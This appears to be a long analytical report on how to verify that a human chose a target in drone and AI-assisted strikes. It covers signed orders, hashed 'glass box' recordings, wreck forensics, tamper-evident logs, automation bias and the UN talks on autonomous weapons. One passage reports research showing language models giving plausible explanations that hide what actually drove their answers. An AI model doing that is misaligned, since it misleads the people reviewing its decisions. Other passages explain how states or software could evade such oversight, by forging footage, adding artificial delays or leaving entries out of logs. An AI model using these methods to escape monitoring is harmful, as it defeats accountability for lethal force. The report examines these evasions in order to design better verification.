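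The panel recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. This is sensible for data centres but awkward for drones. An order signed with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s would carry 12,483 bytes of signatures and take about 42 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second. Researchers are looking for shorter signatures, but one candidate, HAWK, suffered a setback in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that an AI system working with a human researcher had found a weakness that halves its effective key strength. Doubling the key length to compensate would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

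Staying with elliptic curves may be riskier still. On 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the affected schemes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, and inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Officials have not confirmed this. If he is right, the 64-byte signature, which suits a slow radio best, should be abandoned first. For systems that cannot yet move, the NSA's stopgaps are a larger curve, whose 96-byte signatures take 0.3 seconds to send, and RSA, an older scheme whose 384-byte signatures take 1.3 seconds.

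Adding a new algorithm does not protect a drone that still accepts the old one. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) points out that an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate any signer whose old public key is still trusted. A munition may sit in a depot for ten years with such a key in its memory. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Even if the builder made the key replaceable, someone still has to open the crate and load the new key before the munition comes within range of a jammer.

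## Proving that a human chose the target

A drone with valid keys and an order still in force can attack something that no person has looked at. The drone checks who signed the order and what it permits, and these checks give the same result whether a pilot or a computer picked the target. Outsiders have even less evidence, and if a government says that a pilot chose a truck and its enemy says that software did, they cannot tell from the burnt-out truck which is true.

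The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed settling such disputes with records that a state keeps but cannot secretly rewrite. They wrote their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who oppose autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024) restated the scheme with some additions in *Verification Is Possible*.

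### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

The scheme assumes a treaty that allows remotely operated weapons but bans autonomous ones, except for a few systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Inspectors for most arms treaties look for objects, such as missiles or centrifuges. But under this treaty, the banned weapon and the permitted one could be the same aircraft with the same camera and missile. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting one into the other "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch."

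Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to find that much too intrusive. He is probably right. In September 2026 Turkey said that a new UN text on autonomous weapons should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Even if inspectors read all the code and found no autonomous mode, the owner could upload a different version after they left. A hash of the installed software has the same limit, since it shows only which version was on the drone on the day of the inspection.

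Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed drones because it would be much easier to check. Bomb bays, guns and missile mountings are visible from outside. But around 40 countries own armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give the drones up. He and Gubrud therefore stopped trying to prove in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. Their treaty would require a human to order every attack and the state to be able to show afterwards that a human did.

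### The glass box

The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and other data on the screen, along with the commands. A separate camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The recording also includes codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, which might be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator gives the command to engage, the system cuts out the part of the recording from just before the target was selected until just after the command, and computes its hash.
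3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash and the time of the command. The name is a play on "black box", because the device's hardware and software would be public. The recording itself stays with the state.
4. The console sends the hash and time over the control link to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately records when the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
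5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically. They check that the boxes work and are properly installed, and copy the hashes and times. Altmann's later version also allows them to download these remotely from a national server.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of certain attacks, which they pick at random or because something looked suspicious. They hash what the state hands over and compare the results with the hashes they already hold.

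For an attack to pass, two things must be true:

SHA-256(recording handed over) = hash collected earlier

time of command < time of firing

(Any sound hash function would do. Neither version of the scheme names one.)

The delay makes the scheme more acceptable to armies, since a state reveals no footage while the enemy could still use it. Altmann suggests waiting months, though probably not much longer than a year. But the state has committed itself to one version of events from the start. A digital signature alone would not achieve this, because a state could doctor the recording and sign it a year later.

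The organisation would have to guard the inspectors' database more carefully than Gubrud and Altmann's paper implies. They say that a thief who stole it would get "only strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times stored beside them. Those times would show how many attacks each console had ordered and when, which an enemy would find useful.

### Two attacks on a truck

Suppose that the same armed drone fires missiles at two trucks on one afternoon, and the boxes record these invented times:

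| Event | Where the time is stored | First truck | Second truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects the truck | Console recording | 14:02:31.0 | 15:10:09.0 |
| Operator gives the command | Console's glass box | 14:02:44.0 | 15:10:22.1 |
| Missile leaves the drone | Drone's glass box | 14:02:45.2 | 15:10:20.5 |
| Hash and time reach the drone | Drone's glass box | 14:02:46.0 | 15:10:24.1 |

The first attack is consistent. The missile left 1.2 seconds after the command, and the console's message arrived 0.8 seconds later. If the state later produces a recording with the right hash, inspectors can watch the operator look at the truck for 13 seconds and then press the button.

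In the second attack, the missile left 1.6 seconds before the command that supposedly launched it. The drone may have fired on its own and the operator approved it afterwards. The recording may still be intact, and its hash may match, because the fault is in the order of events.

Clock drift could also provide an innocent explanation. If the quartz clocks in the two boxes drift in opposite directions, they can be 3.5 seconds apart a day after being set, so the command for the second truck may really have come first. The same error could hide a violation in the first attack. Inspectors would need to know when each clock was last set and treat any gap smaller than the possible error as inconclusive. Gubrud and Altmann do not give a tolerance.

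A designer could avoid the clock problem by preventing the weapon from firing until the console's message arrived. The weapon would then have proof of a command before every shot. But the scheme would no longer just record commands. It could also block them, so jamming could stop a legitimate attack.

### What a match proves

A matching hash proves that the recording existed by the time the inspectors collected the hash, and that nobody has changed it since. The time stamp suggests that the recording already existed at the moment of the attack, but this is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the glass box, which the inspected state holds for weeks between inspections. The copy on the drone shows that the console and the drone were in contact around the time of firing.

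None of this proves that the recording is genuine. A state could feed old video into the console while someone pressed the buttons on camera, or let a program send the command. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They aim only for evidence that is hard to forge, and forging video has become much easier since 2013.

Forging the footage is still difficult. The state has to finish the fake before the hash goes into the box, or at the latest before the inspectors come, when it doesn't yet know which attacks they will pick or what a passer-by filmed on a phone. If the fake shows an empty road and the phone video shows a bus, the state can't add the bus afterwards. This is an advantage over asking for the footage after a scandal, when the state already knows what it has to explain.

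### Missing attacks and missing drones

Inspectors can detect a changed recording much more easily than an attack that nobody recorded, so a state that wanted to cheat would use a drone without a glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and inspectors would periodically check the boxes and collect their data. That was a reasonable demand in 2013, when most armed drones were aircraft that returned to base. At five minutes each, checking a million small drones once would take 83,000 hours, or about 40 inspectors working full time for a year, and many of the drones would be gone before an inspector reached them.

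Altmann argues that the technology is not a big hurdle. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, the necessary software is widely used, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. The argument is plausible for a large missile-carrying aircraft, but less obviously so for a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

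A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its own glass box. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. The inspectors would then lose the independent check in the second truck's case, because both sets of evidence would come from the station. The link also tends to fail just before impact, so nobody may see the end of the flight. If it does, the console's recording will be identical whether the drone hits the truck the pilot picked or its software switches to a bus behind it.

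A state may not want to show a recording, even when one should exist. Gubrud and Altmann assume that treaty members will accept inspections, share some data, and install monitoring devices with published software, as long as this reveals and costs little. Altmann calls political will the main problem and says it is unknown whether states will ever choose to release their original records. The Pentagon never released its second review of the 2019 Barisha strike, even though that case involved only one vehicle.

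The treaty would also need a rule for recordings that a state says it has lost. Counting every missing recording as a violation would condemn an honest army whose command post was shelled, but excusing the losses would make losing recordings the easiest way to cheat. A sensible compromise would be to require a second copy stored far from the front and to check whether the missing recordings are mainly incriminating ones, since shelling should not produce that pattern.

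According to Altmann, engineers still have to develop the glass boxes, the algorithms and the communication with inspectors, and test them in simulations. The scheme also needs rules for weapons that destroy themselves, research on how to include automatic close-in defences, and a systematic study of cheating. Hardware tests would follow, with states taking part, as some have in joint projects on verifying nuclear disarmament. He described no prototype in 2024, eleven years after he and Gubrud presented the scheme as a "conceptual sketch".

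### Wrecks and reaction times

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, starts from the same problem with software but looks for evidence that investigators can gather without the accused state's help. Armies that use huge numbers of drones also lose many of them, so investigators can collect the wrecks. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video, and its components can show where it came from and what it could do.

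According to Kallenborn, a drone's lack of any means of receiving remote commands would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A specialised AI chip would not be conclusive, because the drone may use it only to steer towards a target that a human has picked. But he considers the lack of such a chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous.

Both of his stronger claims need qualifying. A drone without a receiver may be flying to coordinates that a person entered before launch. A weapon can also choose targets without an AI chip, as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy arguably did decades ago. Investigators need to find out what the sensors and software did together.

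Ukraine is already trying this kind of work. Ukrainian experts examined the wreck of a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in July 2026, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, a Norwegian news report citing the New York Times. Ukraine's armed forces believe that such drones act independently as they approach a target. Unless the logs survive, a wreck is much better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did on its last flight. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators lack the reference copies of software available for commercial models. The attacker's enemy also usually holds the wreck, so a neutral investigator would want to know who had handled it.

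Kallenborn's other source of evidence is the weapon's behaviour, since a machine may respond far faster than any person could, and sensors might detect that. If a vehicle leaves a garage and a circling drone turns towards it a twentieth of a second later, it turned too soon for a pilot to have reacted to the screen. But a pilot might have picked the vehicle ten minutes before and told the drone to wait until it moved. Programmers could also add a delay to make the drone seem human-controlled, though it would then lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

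The number of drones is another clue, because hundreds that keep adapting to events probably do not each have a pilot. But drones following preplanned GPS routes can look similar from a distance, so investigators would have to see them respond to something unplanned.

Kallenborn thinks these methods would be most useful in combination and would deter only some violations, which seems right. They also fit well with the glass box. Altmann lists suspiciously fast reactions and swarms that would need "unrealistically many operators" as reasons to request a recording. Outside observers could identify the suspicious attack, and the state could then clear itself by producing the recording. If the state had registered no such drone, the wreck would also be evidence of that omission.

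### Twenty seconds per target

An operator may press a button without having judged anything, so an intact recording of the press doesn't prove that a human chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann saw this difficulty in the Pentagon's 2012 rules, which relied on a human operator to "select" targets. They asked whether the operator had to move a cursor to the target, or could just say "Go" when the machine offered only one. They wanted one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Few strikes planned with today's decision-support systems would meet that standard.

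The best-known allegation of cursory approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

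The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The public evidence does not establish how long a typical review took. If the sources are right about the pace, one officer could in principle have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

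Reliable records would help with this dispute because they would show when each name appeared on the screen and when someone approved it. The Gubrud–Altmann scheme would not have produced them. It covers only uncrewed weapons, and Israel can bomb a house from a piloted jet. Its recording also begins shortly before the operator selects a target. If software and an analyst put a man on a list three weeks earlier, the recording would not include that step, which may have mattered most.

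Experiments make the officers' account credible but don't confirm it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that alerted them to events needing a response, and some had only the instruments. Students with the computer responded to about 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it responded to about 97%. Some students also followed wrong advice from the computer when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

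In a more recent experiment that was closer to military work, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with and without advice (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Neither experiment tested trained officers in combat, and both had low stakes. Officers may check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because they are exhausted and have many more targets to review.

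A record is stronger evidence that an officer did not exercise judgment than that she did. If the colonel in the earlier example approved forty strikes in four minutes without opening any of the videos, the log is close to conclusive evidence that she did not exercise judgment. If she spent ten minutes on each strike, she may have been studying the footage or answering email, and the length of time doesn't show which. Once officers learn that inspectors look at the time taken, some will wait before clicking.

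But the prospect of review may improve behaviour. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer automation-bias errors. This is probably the best argument for recording approvals, though it depends on officers believing that someone will review the records. An army could also measure the problem directly by inserting targets it knows to be wrong into training exercises and counting how many its officers approve.

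### What the UN talks decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which takes decisions by consensus. In September 2026 its expert group adopted a report setting out elements for a possible agreement. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing people without intervention by its operator, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group's chairman said, in the same United Nations transcript as Turkey's statement, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing."

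That definition makes verification harder. It would cover a remotely operated drone with an autonomous mode that nobody has ever switched on, and Altmann says inspectors cannot rule out such a capability in advance.

The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. A June draft had said "human judgement and control", and delegates argued at length over which word "human" should modify. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

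한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, draws a distinction between judgment and control that Pakistan had proposed a year earlier. Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. The glass box can provide reasonable evidence of control but little of judgment.

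The report gives states wide discretion over what control requires. Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not demand constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

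The expert group came closest to requiring records in a clause of the June draft that said states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons operate. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham proposed defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements.

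Britain's delegate read the term differently, saying that traceability was generally about reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not finding the accountable decision-maker. The delegate suggested keeping only "explainability". On that reading, a weapon could be fully traceable even if nobody had recorded who approved its target. The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

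The final report contains none of these terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. 한겨레21 found that the group had also deleted a limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, one of the few limits that a machine can check without interpreting anything.

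The drafts offered little support for independent verification from the start. The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations. It did not require them to record attacks or allow outside inspections. It also called for them to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", without specifying how.

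By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the convention's members. The review conference in Geneva in November did not start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused, in the early hours of 21 November, to accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The states instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that they aim to develop the new rules within two years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The conference set no requirements for attack records or inspections.

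Even if the talks succeed, the 2013 scheme may not fit the resulting agreement. Gubrud and Altmann designed it for a treaty under which almost any attack without a human command is a violation. The September report would allow autonomous weapons that can comply with the law, so a missing command would not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors would need to know what limits a commander had approved and whether the weapon had stayed within them. A glass box could store the hash of a signed order, such as the captain's patrol order, alongside the hash of the weapon's data.

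States could try some of this without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they lodge hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording was authentic. A government accused of letting a machine choose a target could then answer the accusation, if it had started lodging hashes before the accusation was made.

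## Tamper-evident logs of AI-assisted decisions

A hash lodged in advance can help verify a record only if somebody kept that record. Armed forces keep most records for their own use, to train crews, find faults and investigate complaints. These records are also the best evidence of whether the machine did what the order said, the last of the four questions about a strike. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the people it might embarrass often run the computer that stores it, and an administrator can edit a database without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes and deletions but cannot prevent them.

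### Four entries about a warehouse

The usual method is a hash chain. The logging software hashes each entry together with the code of the entry before it:

code of entry n = SHA-256(code of entry n − 1 + entry n)

Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry, and the last one stands for the whole log in 32 bytes.

Suppose that targeting software recommends a strike on a warehouse, and the log should contain four entries:

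1. 21:04:10. The software recommends the strike and expects no civilian casualties.
2. 21:04:55. After a new thermal image, the software expects six.
3. 21:05:20. The colonel approves.
4. 21:09:02. The munition hits the warehouse.

The table compares an accurate log with two misleading ones, using invented codes cut to four characters. In one, an officer changes the six to a zero the next morning. In the other, someone has switched off the logging of revised estimates, so the software never writes entry 2.

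| Entry | Honest log | Entry 2 altered | Entry 2 never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | a3f0 | a3f0 | a3f0 |
| Revised estimate | 5b72 | c44e | none |
| Approval | e91c | 71ab | 9d35 |
| Strike | 08d6 | f20d | 2ec8 |
| Last code, as sent to headquarters that night | 08d6 | 08d6 | 2ec8 |

If the officer changes only the number, entry 2 no longer matches its code. He can recalculate that code and all the later ones in a moment, making the log consistent again. But its last code is now f20d, while headquarters received 08d6 on the night of the strike. To hide the change, he would have to alter that copy too, so it should be kept somewhere he cannot reach.

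In the last column, every code is correct and headquarters' copy matches. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the software would number the three it wrote from 1 to 3. Deleting entry 2 the next morning, however, would have been as easy to catch as altering it. An investigator can find the omission only with some independent reason to expect an entry. For example, the server that processes thermal images might have its own log that records a second estimate at 21:04:55.

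### Keys that change after every entry

A jammed drone cannot send its latest code to headquarters, and the enemy may capture it before the jamming ends. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log for machines in this position. Their conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The machine and a trusted computer start with a shared secret key, A₀. For each entry j, the machine then computes, in slightly simplified form:

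Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ)

Y is the hash chain, and Z is a message authentication code made with the current key. The machine then replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ but cannot work out A₅₀₀ or any earlier key. They can write false entries from then on but cannot rewrite the first 500. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every entry. The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, which keeps the earlier entries secret if the enemy captures the drone.

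Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after an intruder takes control, and that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting the log file. The trusted computer can detect the deletion, but only if the logging machine eventually contacts it. In a mailing-list exchange, *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey added that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", a condition that the machine in the last column of the table did not meet.

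Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* points out that an intruder can also delete the newest entries. The remaining entries are genuine, so the log appears to have stopped early. Schneier and Kelsey's design ends each log with a closing entry that an intruder cannot forge for an earlier point, but a drone that crashes never writes one. Ma and Tsudik instead combine the codes for all the entries into one running code and erase the separate ones. The intruder then finds only the code for the full log and cannot work out the code for a shorter one.

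In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, machines also record one another's current chain codes in their logs. The captain's six patrol drones could do this over a short-range radio. If the enemy captured one drone and cut its log short, a code stored on another drone would show that the log had once been longer.

### Checking one entry among millions

Checking a single entry in a hash chain means working through everything between it and a code the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree is faster. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code, the root, remains. For the warehouse log:

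root = hash(hash(h₁, h₂), hash(h₃, h₄))

Here h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the four entries. To prove that the colonel's approval is in the log, the army hands over entry 3, h₄ and the combined hash of h₁ and h₂. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the copy lodged earlier. The auditor need not read the other entries, which is useful when they concern other secret targets.

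The longer the log, the more data a Merkle tree saves compared with a hash chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a prototype could prove one event's place among 80 million with 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. A similar proof shows that a later version of the log only adds to an earlier one. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses Merkle trees for public logs of website certificates, so the technique is well established outside the military.

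Crosby and Wallach write that tampering can't be detected if nobody ever examines the log. Even when people do check, a dishonest log keeper could send one root hash to headquarters and a different one to the inspector general, and each would look fine on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore have auditors compare the roots they receive, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

### What to write down

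A perfectly protected log is little use if it contains only "target recommended" and "approved". A useful record of a targeting recommendation would hold at least the following:

| Item | In the warehouse example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Hashes of both thermal images and an intercepted call, with the files stored elsewhere | What the software had to work with |
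| Model version | A hash of the model | Whether engineers had changed it since testing |
| Settings | Written instructions, confidence threshold, random seed | Whether someone had lowered the bar for a target |
| Screen | An image of the page the colonel had open | Whether the six was visible or behind a tab |
| Alternatives | A smaller munition, or waiting until morning | Whether a less harmful option was on offer |
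| Human changes | The colonel chose a different munition | Which parts of the plan were hers |
| Time spent | Opened at 21:05:02, approved at 21:05:20 | That she had 18 seconds |
| Result | The munition's last position and video, and a later damage assessment | Whether it hit the right roof |

What the colonel's screen displayed is probably the easiest thing to leave out of the record. A database can show that the software had raised its estimate to six before the approval, but the colonel may have been looking at a page that still showed zero. The record should also begin when the software first listed the warehouse, not when it asks for approval.

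An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes part of this. It imagines an Australian commander with ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software, which Australians "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". It suggests that units keep a record of each such strike, including the model used, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. It also suggests a drill in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the model's identifier, its confidence and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. Units could already try this with paper and a radio. But the drill is one article's proposal, and the model's owner may not tell an ally what data it was trained on.

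### Running the model again

If a log saves only the inputs and the model, rerunning them after a complaint may not reproduce what a large language model originally recommended. These models usually choose each word by weighted random sampling, so the same request can produce a strike recommendation on one run and a request for more surveillance on the next. Rerunning mostly works for a small image classifier, because the same picture and model version give nearly the same score.

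Saving the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, helps to reproduce an output but may not be enough. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests it is handling. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the software picks, and every later word may then change. It could also move a score from just above a 95% threshold to just below it. If the software consulted a live database at 21:04 and nobody saved what it returned, the data may also have changed since. The log therefore has to contain the output itself.

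A model's written explanation does not establish why it recommended a strike. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the recommendation, and the explanation may omit what determined the recommendation. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Those models were much weaker than today's, but an investigator still should not treat an explanation as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

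Suppose the software attributes its recommendation to the intercepted call. An investigator with the saved inputs could run the model a hundred times with the call and a hundred times without it. If the model recommends a strike 90 times with the call and 85 times without it, the call was probably not the main reason for the recommendation.

### Arkin's advisor and the ethical black box

Around 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a "responsibility advisor" for lethal robots. Before a mission, it notifies the operator and commander of what they will be responsible for if they deploy the robot in that situation, and they must explicitly accept this responsibility before they can use the robot. It also notifies them of changes to the robot's configuration, especially to the rules that encode the laws of war and rules of engagement.

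A companion component, the ethical governor, applies those rules during the mission. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan require each rule to include its logical form, along with a short and a detailed description in words for the advisor to use. An officer can then read a description instead of a formula before accepting responsibility for the rule.

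Arkin's group built a preliminary version of the pre-mission part, but the interface for overriding the governor was still a concept. The design also sends a message to military lawyers for review afterwards. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that this would hopefully "discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". He did not know whether the Defense Department would use any of the work, and said researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

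The advisor creates good evidence of who accepted responsibility and for what. But acceptance before a mission cannot show what the robot did during it, and operators who must accept before they can work may soon stop reading what they are accepting.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They were concerned with robot accidents in general, and argued that investigators would need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused harm.

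The comparison with aircraft flight recorders is useful but limited. Engineers can armour an airliner's recorder to survive a crash, and independent investigators normally collect it. A small attack drone can carry little armour, and its wreck often ends up with the enemy. A recorder is better suited to targeting software at headquarters, because the computer survives the strike.

### The Defense AI Profile

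The Defense AI Profile applies the flight-recorder idea to targeting software. *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* (Kamimura, 2026) presents the profile on behalf of the VeritasChain Standards Organization. Kamimura founded the organization, which promotes the profile as its own standard. The profile adapts the organization's format for recording automated share trading. Entries cover the target, the estimate of civilian harm, the nearest protected site, the proposed weapon, and the length of the commander's review. The software chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree from them. The army could deposit the tree's root with a body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross.

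The profile's main rule is that every strike recommendation must have exactly one recorded human decision: authorise, reject, modify, abort, halt or escalate. Recording rejections is a good idea because if an officer has approved 400 recommendations and rejected none, those approvals should be reviewed.

The check pairs recommendations in the log with decisions in the log. It would miss a recommendation that nobody logged, and a program could write the decisions. The warehouse log without entry 2 would pass, since it contains one recommendation and one approval. Kamimura therefore overstates the check by calling it "the mathematical equivalent of proving that a human reviewed every AI targeting recommendation". Kamimura does concede that the profile cannot prevent automation bias, and that a five-second review simply goes into the log as a five-second review.

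The published code has more basic problems:

- One key authenticates both the software's recommendations and the commander's approvals, so an approval is no evidence that the commander's own key was involved. As a placeholder, the code also uses a message authentication code instead of a signature.
- Another program supplies the start and end times of the review. Unless that program specifies otherwise, the record states that the commander reviewed the civilian harm estimate and the legal assessment.
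- The hash leaves out the software version and the commander's rank. Anyone with access to the log could change either without breaking the chain.
- If a captain escalates a recommendation and a colonel then approves it, the checker counts two decisions and reports a violation. It also reports one if a pilot aborts an approved strike because a child has walked into view.

No army could use the code as it stands, though it is only a version 0.1 "Conceptual Draft" and a competent team could fix all of these flaws quickly.

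There is no public sign that any army has adopted the profile. Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (2026), a July draft of the parent framework, describes the trading version and lists possible future ones for medicine, vehicles, public administration and energy, but not for defence. A press release from VeritasChain (2025) announced submissions to 58 regulators in 43 jurisdictions, but these were "informational" and do not imply that any regulator accepted them.

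### When is a record complete?

*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) addresses the omission problem more carefully by specifying in advance which records an action should produce, from whom and by when. The list depends on the outcome. A refused request needs records of the request, the exact action proposed, the decision and the refusal. An action that went ahead also needs status reports and a final result.

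An assessor then reaches one of three findings. The record is complete within its stated scope if everything due has an acceptable entry and there is good reason to think the list of what was due is complete. It is incomplete if something due is missing and the assessor has searched everywhere it could be. Otherwise the finding is "unknown".

Suppose the damage assessment for the warehouse was due by midnight and an investigator looks for it at 00:30. If she searches the whole archive and doesn't find it, the record is incomplete. If she doesn't find it but one server is offline, she can't tell whether the record is complete. If the assessment arrives the next day, the record becomes complete but still shows the missed deadline.

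The same test applies to the missing estimate. If the list requires a new estimate after every thermal image, and the image server shows that a second image arrived at 21:04, the record is incomplete. If nobody can establish whether a second image arrived, the finding is "unknown", even if every hash is correct. Checking completeness separately from the hashes is the method's most useful feature, because an army under investigation would want to present an unbroken chain as a full account.

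The investigator also can't compile the list from the records she has received, because anything missing from the records would be missing from the list too. A complete record of one strike doesn't show that the army recorded all its strikes. To check that, she would need a separate count, such as the number of munitions that left the depot.

Wu and Zhang, who work for a security company in Chengdu, have tested the method only on invented cases about disabling a computer account. Someone would also have to write the list for military use, and an army that wrote its own would have reason to keep it short.

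### What Maven and similar systems record

Very little is public about logging in the AI systems that armies already use. Kamimura writes that AI in the Maven Smart System generated about 1,000 targeting recommendations in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury in February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Kamimura also writes that nobody can cryptographically verify whether a human reviewed each one. This may be right, but Kamimura does not describe what Maven records, and the system could have detailed internal logs that outsiders never see.

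It would be unwise to assume that militaries can see what users do on their command networks, since the US Army complained in 2025 that it could not do so on a new one. The Cove's article argues that the Israeli military has a problem over Lavender whichever account is true. If the intelligence officers are right, the procedures could not keep up with the pace of the strikes, and if the military is right, the procedures were adequate but their documentation cannot withstand independent review.

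## Authentic but unlawful orders: shared approval and outside oversight

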